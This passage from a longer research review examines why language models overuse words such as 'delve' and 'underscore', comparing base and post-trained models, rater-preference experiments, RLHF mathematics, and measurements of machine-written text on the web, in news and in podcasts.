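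| "in the heart of" | 40 | 42 | 41 | The model copies its data, so claim 3 is false for this phrase |
| "a nuanced approach" | 4 | 5 | 50 | The excess arises after pre-training |
| "in conclusion" | 4 | 30 | 35 | The base model already has most of the excess |

The comparison is fair only if both versions of the model continue the same half-finished passages with the same sampling settings. Because recent base models such as Llama may have learned from chatbot output, Milička and colleagues also used davinci-002, an older OpenAI base model. They likened the older model to steel made before the first nuclear tests, which is free of fallout.

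### The 21 words and their possible causes

Juzek and Ward (2024) analyzed 26.7 million biomedical abstracts from PubMed and found about 7,300 words that had become significantly more frequent between 2020 and 2024. Starting with the largest percentage increases, they independently crossed out words with an obvious explanation, such as "omicron", until they had 50 unexplained ones. They then had ChatGPT-3.5 write 9,953 abstracts from summaries of human ones, and kept only the 21 words it used significantly more often than the human authors. This removed words such as "mash", which had become ten times as common for some other reason. The remaining words' increases from 2020 to 2024 ranged from almost fourfold for "aligns" to 68-fold for "delves".

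The paper then considers why a model would overuse these words:

| Possible cause | What Juzek and Ward found |
|---|---|
| Pre-training data | The words are much rarer in four large text collections than in ChatGPT's abstracts |
| Fine-tuning data | The example answers are secret, and a check of regional varieties of English found nothing |
| Architecture (the design of the network) | Two versions of Llama with the same architecture respond differently to ChatGPT's abstracts |
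| Algorithms, such as the one that splits text into tokens | The two versions share many of these too |
| A link between scientific writing and these words | No test |
| Human feedback | The Llama comparison is consistent with it, but an experiment with raters was inconclusive |
| Settings such as temperature | No test |

The Llama comparison measured how uncertain each model was, on average, as it processed an abstract. Lower figures mean the text was more predictable to the model.

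| Model | Human abstracts | ChatGPT abstracts |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 base | 1.616 | 1.633 |
| Llama 2 chat | 1.051 | 0.886 |
| Llama 3 base | 1.862 | 1.928 |
| Llama 3 chat | 1.174 | 1.165 |
| Llama 3.1 base | 1.854 | 1.838 |
| Llama 3.1 chat | 1.731 | 1.653 |

Post-training made both kinds of text more predictable, especially ChatGPT's. For Llama 2, the figure fell by 0.75 for ChatGPT's abstracts and by 0.57 for human ones, so something in Llama's post-training moved it towards ChatGPT's style. But the figure covers whole abstracts, so it can't show that the 21 words were responsible. The extra drop for ChatGPT's abstracts was much smaller in Llama 3.1 (0.06, compared with 0.18 in Llama 2), possibly because the Llama 3.1 base model had already been trained on chatbot text. ChatGPT's abstracts were slightly more predictable to it than human ones, which suggests this.

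### Counting words before and after post-training

In a 2025 paper, Juzek and Ward counted words in text generated by the base version of Llama 3.2 3B, a small model, and by the finished version, called Instruct. They cut 9,853 abstracts from 2020 in half and had both versions continue each first half. They then used GPT-4o to remove comments and repeated sentences from the output, which left 2.3 million words from the base model and 2.2 million from Instruct. Software labelled each word's part of speech so that the verb "underscore" was counted separately from the noun.

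| Word | Base, per million | Instruct, per million |
|---|---|---|
| nuanced | 0.6 | 51.4 |
| firstly | 2.4 | 119.2 |
| reliance | 1.2 | 40.1 |
| generalizability | 2.4 | 78.5 |
| underscore (verb) | 4.3 | 124.9 |
| radar | 0.6 | 16.4 |

"Nuanced" became about 84 times as common, but that ratio is unreliable because the base model's rate of 0.6 per million amounts to only one or two uses in its entire output. The ratio of 29 for "underscore" is more reliable. "Radar" is on the list because a few of the original abstracts were about radar and only Instruct kept using the word.

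Instruct used 814 words significantly more often than the base model did, and 813 of these more often than the human authors did in the second halves of the same abstracts. The 814 words include 28 of the 32 that earlier research identified as overused by chatbots. This is the best evidence that vocabulary tells arise after pre-training, because topic and genre were the same for both models and the human baseline.

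The study can't separate the effect of preference training from the effects of instruction tuning (fine-tuning on requests and answers), safety training or training to use software tools. Juzek and Ward write that human feedback is the most plausible cause because none of the other steps is known to cause overuse of words. Experiments on other models, described below, make supervised fine-tuning a serious alternative.

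### Do raters prefer these words?

If human feedback is the cause, raters should prefer answers that contain the words. Juzek and Ward tested this twice.

In the 2024 experiment, 201 people in India chose between two abstracts of the same paper, both by ChatGPT-3.5. One contained at least three of the 21 words and the other none. After the researchers excluded inattentive and hasty participants, they had 607 ratings of 30 such pairs. Overall, raters slightly preferred the abstracts without the words, but the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.17).

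In half of the pairs, one abstract had "delve" in its first sentence. Participants chose the other abstract in these pairs about 58% of the time. In the remaining pairs, they chose the abstract with the overused words about 52% of the time, which is well within chance. Juzek and Ward suspect that some participants already associated "delve" with chatbots. They had not originally planned to analyse the "delve" pairs separately, so the result is exploratory and needs further research.

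The way the researchers made the abstracts may also have hidden a real preference. They told ChatGPT which words to use, whether or not the words suited the paper, and one abstract about spinal injuries claimed that its findings "surpass previous knowledge". Raters may have disliked the clumsy sentence rather than the word.

The 2025 experiment avoided this problem. The researchers reduced 50 abstracts to keywords and had Llama 3.2 Instruct write 500 versions of each from the keywords alone. They scored each version by adding up its words, each weighted by how much more often Instruct used it than the base model did. They paired the highest- and lowest-scoring versions of each abstract and kept the 30 pairs with the largest differences in score. In these pairs, the high-scoring versions averaged 7.2 and the low-scoring versions 1.7, while their average lengths were almost identical, at 105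 and 104 words.

The researchers recruited 400 people from countries in the Global South where English is widely used, since AI companies often hire raters there. About 90% were from Africa and 10% from Southeast Asia. Nearly half failed the attention or speed checks. The remaining 213 gave 4,039 ratings and chose the high-scoring version 52.4% of the time.

Juzek and Ward report this as highly significant (p < 0.01), but their test treats all 4,039 ratings as independent, even though each person gave about 19. They also fitted a model that allows for repeated ratings, which implies a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points. That puts the preference only 1.5 standard errors above an even split, short of the usual threshold of about two. The very small p-value they report for this model comes from testing the share against zero instead of 50%.

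The experiment also didn't test the best-known tells, because Juzek and Ward removed every version containing any of the 21 words from their earlier paper. They wanted to avoid a backlash like the one they suspected with "delve". Even so, raters chose the high-scoring version only 46.6% of the time when it contained "nuanced", and 54.5% of the time otherwise. The researchers suggest that "nuanced" may have stood out, but they noticed the pattern only after collecting the data. Sentence patterns that tend to accompany such words, including corrective framing, could also have influenced the choices, although an inspection of the pairs found no clear sign of this.

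### How a slight preference becomes a strong habit

A preference of a few percentage points can still have a large effect on a model. The standard form of RLHF, as Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, set it out, looks for the model that maximises

average reward − β × (divergence from the reference model).

The reference model is the model before this stage, usually the one produced by supervised fine-tuning. The divergence is the average of ln(π/π₀) over the trained model's answers, where π is the probability the trained model gives an answer and π₀ is the probability the reference model gives it. As before, β is the strength of the constraint.

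At the maximum, r − β ln(π/π₀) must be equal for all answers to a given prompt, where r is an answer's reward. If it were higher for one answer than for another, moving a little probability to that answer would improve the total. Solving for π gives the exponential factor mentioned earlier:

π = π₀ × exp(r/β) ÷ Z,

where Z is a constant that makes the probabilities sum to one.

Suppose a phrase appears in 0.1% of the reference model's answers, answers containing it score 0.3 higher than the rest, and β is 0.1. The factor is exp(0.3 ÷ 0.1), or about 20. The phrase's share of answers rises to (0.1 × 20.1) ÷ (0.1 × 20.1 + 99.9), or about 2%. The result depends heavily on β:

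| β | Factor | Share of answers with the phrase |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.35 | 0.13% |
| 0.3 | 2.7 | 0.27% |
| 0.1 | 20 | 2.0% |
| 0.05 | 403 | 29% |

*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for rewards that only mark an answer as valid or invalid. When β is small, any advantage in reward eventually outweighs closeness to the reference model, and training tends to concentrate the output on a few answers.

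A reward advantage of 0.3 is modest. Reward models usually assume that raters choose answer A over answer B with probability

exp(r_A) ÷ (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B)),

so a difference of 0.3 means that they choose A about 57% of the time. Under this assumption, the factor by which a phrase grows is simply the raters' odds of choosing it, raised to the power 1/β. At 57.4%, the odds are 1.35, and 1.35 to the power of 10 is about 20. The same relation holds for direct preference optimization, which Meta used for Llama 3.

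By this formula, the preference measured in the 2025 experiment seems too weak to explain the whole excess. Odds of 52.4 to 47.6 give a factor of 2.6 when β is 0.1. For "underscore" to become 29 times as common, raters would have to choose answers containing it about 58% of the time. The experiment may have underestimated the real preference, since careless participants would have pulled the result towards 50%. Meta may also have used a smaller β, or something else may have added to the effect.

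The reward model may amplify a phrase by favouring a surface feature more strongly than the raters it learned from. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) tests for this by editing answers to add or remove a feature, then comparing how strongly the feature correlates with human preferences and with the reward model's. If the correlation is stronger for the reward model, it relies on the feature too much. A developer can also reward a style directly, as OpenAI did with the goblins.

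The formula describes the ideal end point of training, but a real run may stop well short of it. It also treats a phrase's reward as fixed, but a real reward model might reward "underscores" in an abstract and penalise it in a recipe.

### Why raters might prefer such phrases

The best-known explanation is that raters reward their own regional English. The journalist Alex Hern put forward this theory, which Willison summarises in *How cheap, outsourced labour in Africa is shaping AI English*. AI companies often hire annotators in countries such as Nigeria, where many people have excellent English and wages are low. Formal Nigerian writing has a somewhat different vocabulary, and many Nigerians objected on Twitter when the investor Paul Graham suggested that "delve" was a sign of bad writing. If annotators find "delve" natural, they might rank answers containing it higher.

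There is good evidence that Africans do this kind of work. Journalists spent a year investigating the industry for Tech Policy Press' *How AI Hype Masks the Exploitation of African Workers* and spoke to people in Nigeria, Kenya and South Africa who train models like ChatGPT. But their reporting doesn't show that those workers ranked the answers that shaped ChatGPT's vocabulary, or that they preferred "delve".

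Juzek and Ward searched for their 21 words in the International Corpus of English, which covers many national varieties, and found no sign that the words were especially common in any of them. This is evidence against a large difference between dialects, but most of the samples contain only about a million words. In Juzek and Ward's news collection, the four forms of "delve" together occur about four times per million words. A variety that used them ten times as often would stand out in a sample of that size, but one that used them twice as often might not.

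Neither rating experiment can settle whether the dialect theory is right, because neither had a comparison group from Britain or the United States. The participants in India disfavored "delve", and the African participants were never shown it. A better test would give the same pairs to raters in Lagos, Nairobi, London and Chicago and compare their choices. Anyone defending the dialect theory would also have to explain why GPT-4o mini uses "delves" far less than ChatGPT-3.5 did and "underscores" far more. Juzek and Ward list deliberate intervention by OpenAI and raters' reactions to overuse among the possible reasons for the change.

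The raters' age could also explain the preference, since raters tend to be young. Almost all of the 21 words were already becoming more common before ChatGPT, so models may have sped up a change already under way among younger writers. The task itself could also be responsible. Raters are often underpaid and in a hurry, and someone skimming an unfamiliar text may take certain words as a sign of quality. If so, raters from any country would show the same preference under the same conditions. Juzek and Ward leave the choice between dialect, age and task to future research.

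People may also simply prefer familiar wording. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, call this typicality bias, and they cite psychological research in which people found familiar, easily processed text more truthful and better written. To measure it, they treated the reward as

r = quality + α × ln π₀ + noise,

where π₀ is the probability a base model gives the answer. A positive α means that, of two equally good answers, raters prefer the one the base model finds more predictable.

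The estimate of α comes from 6,874 pairs of answers in HelpSteer, a public set of human ratings. The two answers in each pair had the same rating for correctness, so any difference in their helpfulness ratings had to come from something else. The estimate was 0.57 ± 0.07 with the Llama 3.1 405B base model and 0.65 ± 0.07 with the GLM 4.5 base model, so raters preferred the more predictable answers. But the more predictable of two equally correct answers may also be clearer or better organised.

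Putting this reward into the earlier formula gives equally good answers a new probability proportional to

π₀ raised to the power γ, where γ = 1 + α/β.

This has the same effect as lowering the temperature. Suppose the reference model uses a stock phrase 60% of the time and a fresher wording 40% of the time. The trained model uses the stock phrase 69% of the time if γ is 2 and 88% of the time if γ is 5. The estimates of α can't be used directly in the formula with a typical β, because Zhang and colleagues calculated them from the average probability per token and a human rating scale, while the formula uses the probability of a whole answer and a reward model's scores.

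Typicality bias would give journalism a second way to influence models. During pre-training, the base model could learn to produce common news phrases more often than the alternatives, and raters could then reinforce those phrases because they sound familiar. No one would have to favour journalism deliberately. The explanation works best for sentence patterns that are already frequent, such as the templates Shaib and colleagues found in the pre-training data.

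Typicality bias doesn't explain the vocabulary tells well. It raises probabilities to a power above one, which makes common choices more common at the expense of rare ones. Llama's base model used "nuanced" less than once per million words, so typicality bias alone should have made the word even rarer, unless it was the likeliest choice in the few places where it fitted. The instruct model used it far more often. Something else must have favoured such words, either a preference for impressive vocabulary or the example answers used in fine-tuning.

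### Supervised fine-tuning as a source

*LLMs and the Homogenization of Teaching* (2026) shows that fine-tuning alone can produce stock phrases, even when people wrote all the examples. The researchers fine-tuned a model on human comments on essays. The model repeated three-word phrases three to four times as often as people did, including "Great start!" and "Why is this relevant?" Questions appeared in 41.5% of its comments, compared with 27% of those in the training data.

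This tests claim 3 directly because it compares the model's output with its own fine-tuning data, and in this case the claim is true. Supervised fine-tuning penalises a model for departing from the rates in its examples, so the excess needs a further explanation. Sampling settings that favour likely tokens could contribute. A model that can't identify what a particular essay needs may also produce comments that suit almost any essay.

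Open models that publish a version after each stage allow a more detailed comparison. Parikh (2026), in *The One-Word Census*, asked 105 models 96 questions that each allowed many one-word answers, such as "Name a tree." The models mostly agreed on their favourites, and when Parikh simply asked for a word, 46% of the answers were "serendipity". Parikh then put the same questions to successive versions of open models. The results for the largest, OLMo 3.1 32B, were:

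| Stage | Answers that match the 105 models' favourite | "Serendipity" when asked for any word |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 23% | 0% |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 54% | 14% |
| After preference training | 58% | 7% |
| After reinforcement learning | 57% | 2% |

Preference training halved the use of "serendipity", but the biggest change came with supervised fine-tuning. Some of that change was only the model learning to answer questions at all. When Parikh measured the probabilities of the most popular answers directly, the base model already ranked the overall favourite first in 68% of categories. Fine-tuning left that figure unchanged but increased the favourites' share of the probability. So for many questions, fine-tuning strengthened a preference the model had acquired in pre-training.

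"Serendipity" appears in only 395 of the 2.15 million fine-tuning examples. Some of these teach the model to use software tools, and in them an artificial random-word generator returns "serendipity" 21 times, more than any other word. This may be a coincidence, and two smaller open models with similar training never gave the word when Parikh asked them in the same way. The test covers only single-word answers, so it can't show when a phrase such as "a testament to" becomes common in prose.

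*Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) attributes the effect more evenly to different training stages. The researchers asked models to give answers in specified proportions and measured how far the actual proportions were off, on a scale from 0 (exactly right) to 1 (no overlap). For OLMo 2, the distance rose from 0.236 in the base model to 0.321 after supervised fine-tuning, 0.411 after preference training and 0.442 after reinforcement learning with checkable rewards. Fine-tuning and preference training contributed about equally to the increase.

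The same study compared base and finished versions of three other models. The distance grew by 0.15 for Llama 3.1 8B, which was trained with RLHF, and by 0.26 for Mistral 7B, whose developer publicly describes only supervised fine-tuning. A model can evidently become less varied without humans ranking its answers. Reduced variety is related to overusing a phrase, but it doesn't determine which phrase a model will favour.

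Post-training can also remove a habit. *The Last Fingerprint* (2026) reports that the Llama 3.1 8B base model used 0.49 em dashes per 1,000 words in short essays, while the finished version used none. An OpenAI model in the same study used 14.03. The study concludes that Meta's training suppressed the dash and OpenAI's amplified it. The evidence for suppression is thin, since the base model produced only four dashes in 8,186 words. The amplification is an inference, because the study had no OpenAI base model for comparison.

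### A study that found no significant difference

In *From Context Shift to Stylistic Collapse*, Mahapatra (2026) argues that human feedback and instruction tuning do not cause the typical chatbot style. The study covers 17 models, including four small ones that Mahapatra trained to test a remedy. The other 13 each wrote 1,000 texts across 15 essay topics, such as the benefits and drawbacks of remote work. A program counted 24 features, including headings, bullet points, semicolons and the phrase "delve into". Mahapatra divided each feature's rate by its rate in a sample of 100,000 training documents and averaged the 24 ratios for each model.

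Four base models had a finished counterpart:

| Model | Base, average ratio | Finished, average ratio | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 1B | 8.1 | 104.6 | 0.26 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 4.0 | 10.9 | 0.26 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12.4 | 10.6 | 0.89 |
| Mistral 7B | 2.9 | 7.0 | 0.46 |

The average ratio more than doubled in three of the four pairs, but none of the differences is statistically significant, and Mahapatra concludes that post-training doesn't make the style worse. With only 24 features, whose ratios range from zero to over 2,000, the test could easily miss a real difference. The Mistral comparison also mixes versions, pairing a version 0.3 base model with a version 0.2 post-trained model.

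A single feature can dominate these averages. Headings in the finished OLMo model had a ratio of about 2,097, which contributes 87 of the model's 104.6 average. That ratio is so high partly because Mahapatra compared OLMo with a sample of Dolma, an open corpus. Headings were about 800 times rarer in that sample than in the sample of the Pile used for most other models. The same output would have a ratio of about 2.6 if measured against the Pile sample.

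Mahapatra proposes two mechanisms that could amplify a phrase without any change in the model's preferences. One is context shift, a mismatch between the mix of texts in the training data and the kind of text users request. Suppose explanatory essays make up 10% of a corpus and contain "in conclusion" 50 times per million words, while the other texts contain it once per million. The corpus average is then 5.9 per million. A model that writes only essays, and uses the phrase exactly as often as human essayists do, will use it about 8.5 times as often as the corpus average.

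Mahapatra calls the other mechanism absorbing states. Some features make the text that follows more predictable and so tend to repeat themselves. Once a model has written one bullet point, for instance, another is likely. If the chance of continuing a list after each item is 80%, the average list has five items, and at 90% it has ten. A small rise in the chance of starting or continuing a list can therefore add many bullet points. A semicolon has much less influence on what follows. Mahapatra acknowledges that the study did not test either mechanism experimentally.

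Context shift could explain much of the excess that Mahapatra measured, because the baseline was a whole corpus instead of human essays on the same topics. It is a much weaker explanation for the excess in Juzek and Ward's experiment, where both versions of Llama continued the same abstracts and the baseline was the second halves written by the human authors. The two studies also measured different features. Headings and bullet points strongly influence Mahapatra's averages, and the 24 features in that study do not include "nuanced" or "underscore". Most of the apparent conflict therefore comes from differences in features, baselines and statistical tests.

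The result for the Llama 3.1 8B base model is harder to reconcile. It used "delve into" at 178 times the baseline rate, the highest figure for any of the 13 models. The baseline is shaky because it amounts to only about 18 uses in 30 million tokens, but a base model would still have to use the phrase very often to reach that ratio. It may have learned to do so from chatbot text on the web. Mahapatra's prompts could then have triggered this because, unlike half an abstract from 2020, an instruction such as "Write a detailed analysis" resembles a request to a chatbot. Running the same prompts on davinci-002 would help to test this explanation.

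Post-training could also change the context a model assumes it is writing in. A model trained to be a helpful assistant may treat every request, even one to finish an abstract, as a call for explanatory prose. To test this, a researcher could give a base model several pages of an assistant's plainly worded answers before each request. If words such as "underscore" then became as common as in the finished model, post-training would mainly have selected a style the base model already had. If they stayed rare, post-training must have changed the model's word choice more directly.

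*Artificial Epanorthosis*, the main study of corrective framing, names RLHF as probably the decisive cause, by analogy with Juzek and Ward's work on single words. It compares human text only with the output of finished models, not with versions from earlier training stages. The Olmo 3 models would be well suited to a comparison across stages, since their training data and the versions after each stage are public. A researcher could count "isn't just", "more than a" and similar wordings in pre-training documents of one genre, then in each version's continuations of those documents. The fine-tuning examples would need a separate count because they may already contain the pattern.

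## Testing whether model phrasing has entered the public text that later models learn from

Claim 4 holds for a phrase only if the phrase enters a training corpus through machine-written pages. Researchers have closely measured the amount of machine text on the web and more roughly measured the spread of phrases, but they know little about what developers' filters let through.

Most of the evidence comes from Common Crawl, the archive used to build C4 and most of Olmo 3's training data. Any page it collects could end up in the next model's training data.

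### How much of the web models have written

Bestvater and colleagues at the Pew Research Center randomly sampled 10,000 English-language pages from each of the 49 crawls between January 2021 and July 2026. They ran the text through Open Pangram, a detector that scores each page from 0 (fully human) to 1 (fully machine-written). They counted a page as showing signs of AI authorship if it scored 0.2 or more, which brought the results close to those of Pangram's commercial detector. In July 2026, 10% of all pages showed such signs, as did 35% of pages published after ChatGPT's release.

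The two figures differ because much of the web is old. The higher figure, 35%, is less certain because only 10% to 15% of pages contain a publication date that a program can read. Those pages are not a random sample, so the figure may not hold for everything published since 2022.

Graphite's *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans* estimates that about half of new online articles are AI-generated. The company took 55,400 English-language articles and listicles from Common Crawl, dated between January 2020 and March 2026. It ran three detectors, counted an article as AI-generated if most of its text appeared to involve a model, and averaged the results. The AI-generated share of new articles reached 36% a year after ChatGPT's release and 48% after two years. It has stayed near 50% since the start of 2025.

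Timing explains most of the gap between Pew's 35% and Graphite's 50%. Graphite's figure is for articles published in a single quarter, while Pew's covers everything dated since late 2022, including pages from early 2023, when few people were publishing chatbot text. If equal numbers of pages survived from each month, and Graphite's share stayed at 50% until July 2026, its series would average about 39% over the period Pew covers. The choice of pages could account for the rest, because Pew includes dated pages that aren't articles and Graphite doesn't.

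Graphite suggests that growth stopped because publishers found that machine-written articles did poorly in search results. Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026) points out that many writers now use AI to outline, draft or edit, which makes the two categories harder to separate. Graphite didn't test how well its detectors recognise a machine draft that a person has rewritten, so the number of such articles could be growing despite the measured plateau.

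### What detector errors do to these figures

On pages from before ChatGPT, where practically every flag is a false positive, Open Pangram flagged about 1% in the Pew sample, and Graphite's three detectors flagged between 1.4% and 1.8% of old articles. Let F be the share of pages a detector flags, e the share of human pages it flags by mistake, and c the share of machine-written pages it catches. The true share is then

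(F − e) ÷ (c − e).

If the false positive rate e is 1% and the detector catches all machine text, Pew's 10% becomes 9.1% and its 35% becomes 34.3%. With the error rates Graphite measured, its 49.9% becomes 49.6%. False positives of this size can't explain the rise since 2022 or the gap between the two studies. They matter much more where machine text is rare. In the first half of 2026, Open Pangram flagged 0.8% of .gov pages (five out of 669), compared with 0.2% to 0.4% before ChatGPT.

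Missed pages could have a larger effect. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) reports that Open Pangram caught only about 73% of fully machine-written English texts in collections it had not trained on. At that rate, Pew's 10% would become 12.5% and its 35% would become 47%. The correction is rough because the test texts came mostly from 2023 models and the two studies used different thresholds.

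Visokay and colleagues accounted for such errors in their estimate. They sampled 5.1 million pages in all languages from 71 crawls between January 2019 and August 2026, and used a second detector with a different method on pages containing English. They estimated false-positive rates separately for different kinds of page. For August 2026, they estimated that models had written or edited about 24% of all pages and 32.8% of English-only pages.

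The English figure is more than three times Pew's, although both studies used the same archive and the same main detector, a month apart. One reason is that Visokay and colleagues counted only pages with at least 500 characters of main text, which make up 58% of the pages Common Crawl collected. Bestvater and colleagues mention no such minimum. If the shorter pages contain almost no machine-written prose, 32.8% of the longer pages is about 19% of all pages. A detector that catches 73% of those machine-written pages would flag about 14% of all pages. The different thresholds may account for much of the remaining gap.

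The detector's error rate can also be well above 1%, depending on the pages it checks. At the threshold Visokay and colleagues used, Open Pangram flagged 4.5% of English-only pages from before 2022 and 28.5% of bilingual ones. The errors clustered within particular sites, which suggests that page templates triggered them. When they ran a newer commercial version on 20,100 of the old pages, it flagged only two.

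They estimate that the share of pages with machine text grew by 4.6 percentage points a year between early 2023 and early 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that. This is compatible with Graphite's plateau, because if models write half of all new articles, the share among all pages will keep rising as new pages replace old ones. But steady replacement wouldn't make the rise accelerate, so some of the recent growth probably comes from pages that Graphite doesn't count.

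Nearly four-fifths of the increase in machine text in Common Crawl since 2021 came from the least-linked sites, such as those of a dog-walking service in Louisville and a French roofing contractor. Models had written or edited 27.5% of pages in the least-linked group, compared with 11.6% in the best-linked group. National news outlets belong to the better-linked groups, so they can account for only a small part of the machine text entering Common Crawl.

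### Whether the tells have spread

A detector can show that a page resembles machine writing, but not which phrases the page contains, so Bestvater and colleagues also counted some tells in the pages dated after ChatGPT's release. Their vocabulary list has 27 entries, from "delve" and "tapestry" to ordinary words such as "key" and "essential". The table gives uses per 10,000 words.

| Half-year | Em dashes | AI vocabulary | Corrective framing |
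|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2023 | 5.79 | 11.94 | 0.87 |
| Late 2023 | 4.20 | 21.42 | 1.88 |
| Early 2024 | 5.32 | 25.66 | 1.90 |
| Late 2024 | 4.58 | 23.56 | 2.08 |
| Early 2025 | 6.30 | 24.79 | 2.52 |
| Late 2025 | 8.58 | 28.15 | 2.72 |
| Early 2026 | 11.19 | 26.02 | 2.36 |

Over the three years, em dashes nearly doubled, the listed vocabulary more than doubled and corrective framing nearly tripled. These counts don't depend on the detector, so they are separate evidence that model phrasing has reached the crawl.

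The size of the increase depends heavily on the starting point. Few pages carry a date, and in early 2023 only those from the previous few months could count, so the first row is based on a few thousand pages at most. From late 2023, the vocabulary rose by only 21% and corrective framing by 26%, while em dashes rose to 2.7 times their earlier rate. The table also has no row for pages written before ChatGPT, which would have given a firmer baseline.

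The tells became more common at different times. Almost all of the increase in the listed words had happened by early 2024, and their rate then levelled off even as models wrote more of the web. By then, newer models had dropped some of the words, and writers may have been deleting others. Em dashes did not clearly increase until 2025. If models now avoid them, as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 do, dashes should become rarer in new pages. The pages from 2025 and early 2026 will remain in the archive, though, so a later model could still learn the habit from them.

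Machine-written pages could explain the whole rise without any change in how people write. Suppose human pages stayed at the rates of early 2023 and models wrote a third of the text in early 2026. To produce the rise, model text would have to average about 22 em dashes per 10,000 words, fewer than the roughly 70 that GPT-5 uses. It would also have to use corrective framing about six times as often as human text, which is plausible given Druck's counts. A researcher could check this by counting the tells separately in pages that the detector flags and pages that it doesn't.

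### From the crawl to a training corpus

Developers' quality filters can raise or lower the share of machine-written text. In a crawl where models wrote 24% of pages, a filter that keeps 20% of human-written pages and 30% of machine-written ones raises the machine-written share to 32%. If the filter instead keeps 10% of the machine-written pages, the share falls to 14%.

It is hard to guess whether training corpora contain a larger or smaller share of machine-written text than recent web crawls. Filters trained on chatbot conversations, as Olmo 3's partly were, may favour fluent machine prose. A developer who prefers well-linked sites would collect less of it. Corpora also often combine crawls from many years, and the average machine-written share across all 71 crawls in Visokay and colleagues' study is probably below 10%. Researchers could test this directly in an open corpus by counting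 the same phrases in dated documents before and after filtering.

Scientific papers, which Olmo 3's developers also used, are another place to look for model phrasing. *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (2026) finds that the rate of 20 AI-favoured words more than doubled between 2015 and 2025 in both the abstracts and the full text of arXiv papers.

### Model wording in the news

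Machine text in newspapers matters for the journalism hypothesis because it could return a phrase to the genre it supposedly came from. Juzek (2026), in *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages*, looked for this in News Crawl, a large collection of sentences from online news. For each language, Juzek took up to 100,000 sentences from 2020 and 2021, gave GPT-4.1 mini the first half of each and had it write the rest. Juzek then compared the first 12 words of each continuation with the journalist's own to list the words the model overused. In English, "emphasize" appeared in 5,180 of the model's continuations and 16 of the human ones.

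Juzek then took the 20 most overused content words in each language and compared their frequency in real news from 2020–2021 and 2023–2024. Their frequency rose in 26 of the 34 languages, and by an average of 15.1% across all 34. Words that the model and journalists used equally often fell by 4.5% on average. The overused words rose by 25.5% in English and 70.8% in German, but fell by 29.9% in Japanese and 33.2% in Persian.

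These changes are small compared with the 28-fold excess of "delves" in biomedical abstracts, and a small amount of machine-written text would be enough to cause them. If models use the English words ten times as often as journalists do, they would need to have written about 2.8% of the text to produce a 25.5% rise. If models overuse the words even more, the share would be smaller.

The study can't show that this is what happened. The mix of news sites in the collection changes from year to year, and Juzek couldn't control for it because the data don't identify the source of each sentence. The changing mix may explain some of the large falls as well as some of the rises. Several of the words were already becoming slightly more common before ChatGPT. The average rise also depends on how many words the list includes, and drops to 9.9% for the top 50.

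*AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (Russell, Karpinska and colleagues, 2025) directly audited 186,507 articles that 1,528 American newspapers published online between June and September 2025. The detector Pangram classified 5.2% of them as machine-written and another 3.9% as a mixture of human and machine text. That is more than enough to cause a rise like the one Juzek found in English, though the audit covers a later period and only one country.

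The research team included staff of Pangram Labs, which sells the detector, but the team's checks support the result. The detector flagged five of 5,029 opinion pieces from before ChatGPT, a false-positive rate of 0.1%. On a test set of 1,000 articles, it agreed with the rival detector GPTZero 88% of the time.

Machine text was most common in newsrooms with few resources and on routine subjects. Pangram flagged 9.3% of articles in newspapers with a circulation below 100,000, but only 1.7% in larger ones. The average AI score was highest for weather reports. Of 200 flagged articles that the researchers checked by hand, only seven disclosed the use of AI.

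OpenWebText over-represented the kind of newspaper that used AI least. In the summer of 2025, Pangram flagged only 0.7% of news articles in the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post* and the *Wall Street Journal* combined. A corpus that over-represents national newspapers would therefore contain less machine-written text than one that samples all newspapers equally.

Opinion pages are an exception. Pangram flagged 4.6% of opinion pieces in the same three papers that summer, many of them by guest writers such as politicians and executives. Newspapers can also print machine text when they quote people. In one article that Pangram classified as human, Russell and colleagues found a machine-written quotation about a school grant that someone had probably given the reporter.

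### Pasted text and adopted wording

A tell can spread because people paste model output, or because they pick up a model's wording and use it themselves. A developer with a good detector could remove much of the pasted text from training data, but the detector would not reliably filter out "delve" when a human writer has adopted the word. Adopted wording could also make detectors flag more human text by mistake, and tests on pages from before 2022 wouldn't reveal the increase.

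Written text rarely shows which of the two happened, so researchers turned to speech. *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication* (Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues, 2024) first reported a rise in words that ChatGPT uses disproportionately often, based on 360,445 academic talks on YouTube. Because speakers often write such talks in advance, the researchers also collected podcasts. The enlarged study covers 824,634 episodes from January 2017 to April 2026. The researchers selected spontaneous conversations by requiring at least two speakers who took turns and by training a program to recognise unscripted speech from the audio.

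To identify ChatGPT's favourite words, they had GPT models edit human texts and measured which words became more frequent. They then needed to estimate how often people would have said "delve" if ChatGPT had never come out. For this they used the synthetic-control method, which has four steps:

1. Record the share of episodes containing "delve" in each month before ChatGPT's release.
2. Choose other words that ChatGPT neither favours nor avoids, leaving out close synonyms.
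3. Find a weighted average of those words' frequencies that follows the path of "delve" before the release.
4. Continue the same weighted average after the release and subtract it from the actual figure for "delve".

The method excludes synonyms from the controls because ChatGPT might affect their use too. If speakers replaced "explore" with "delve", use of "explore" would fall and exaggerate the difference between the two. Scientific American's *ChatGPT Is Changing the Words We Use in Conversation* describes the controls in an earlier version of the study as synonyms, which doesn't fit the current method.

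The table shows how far "delve" was above or below its control in months 13 to 18 after ChatGPT's release and in the last six months of the data.

| Podcast category | Months 13 to 18 | Last six months |
|---|---|---|
| Science and technology | +44% | −15% |
| Education | +32% | −11% |
| Business | +31% | −30% |
| Sample of all categories | +9% | −35% |
| Sports | −7% | – |

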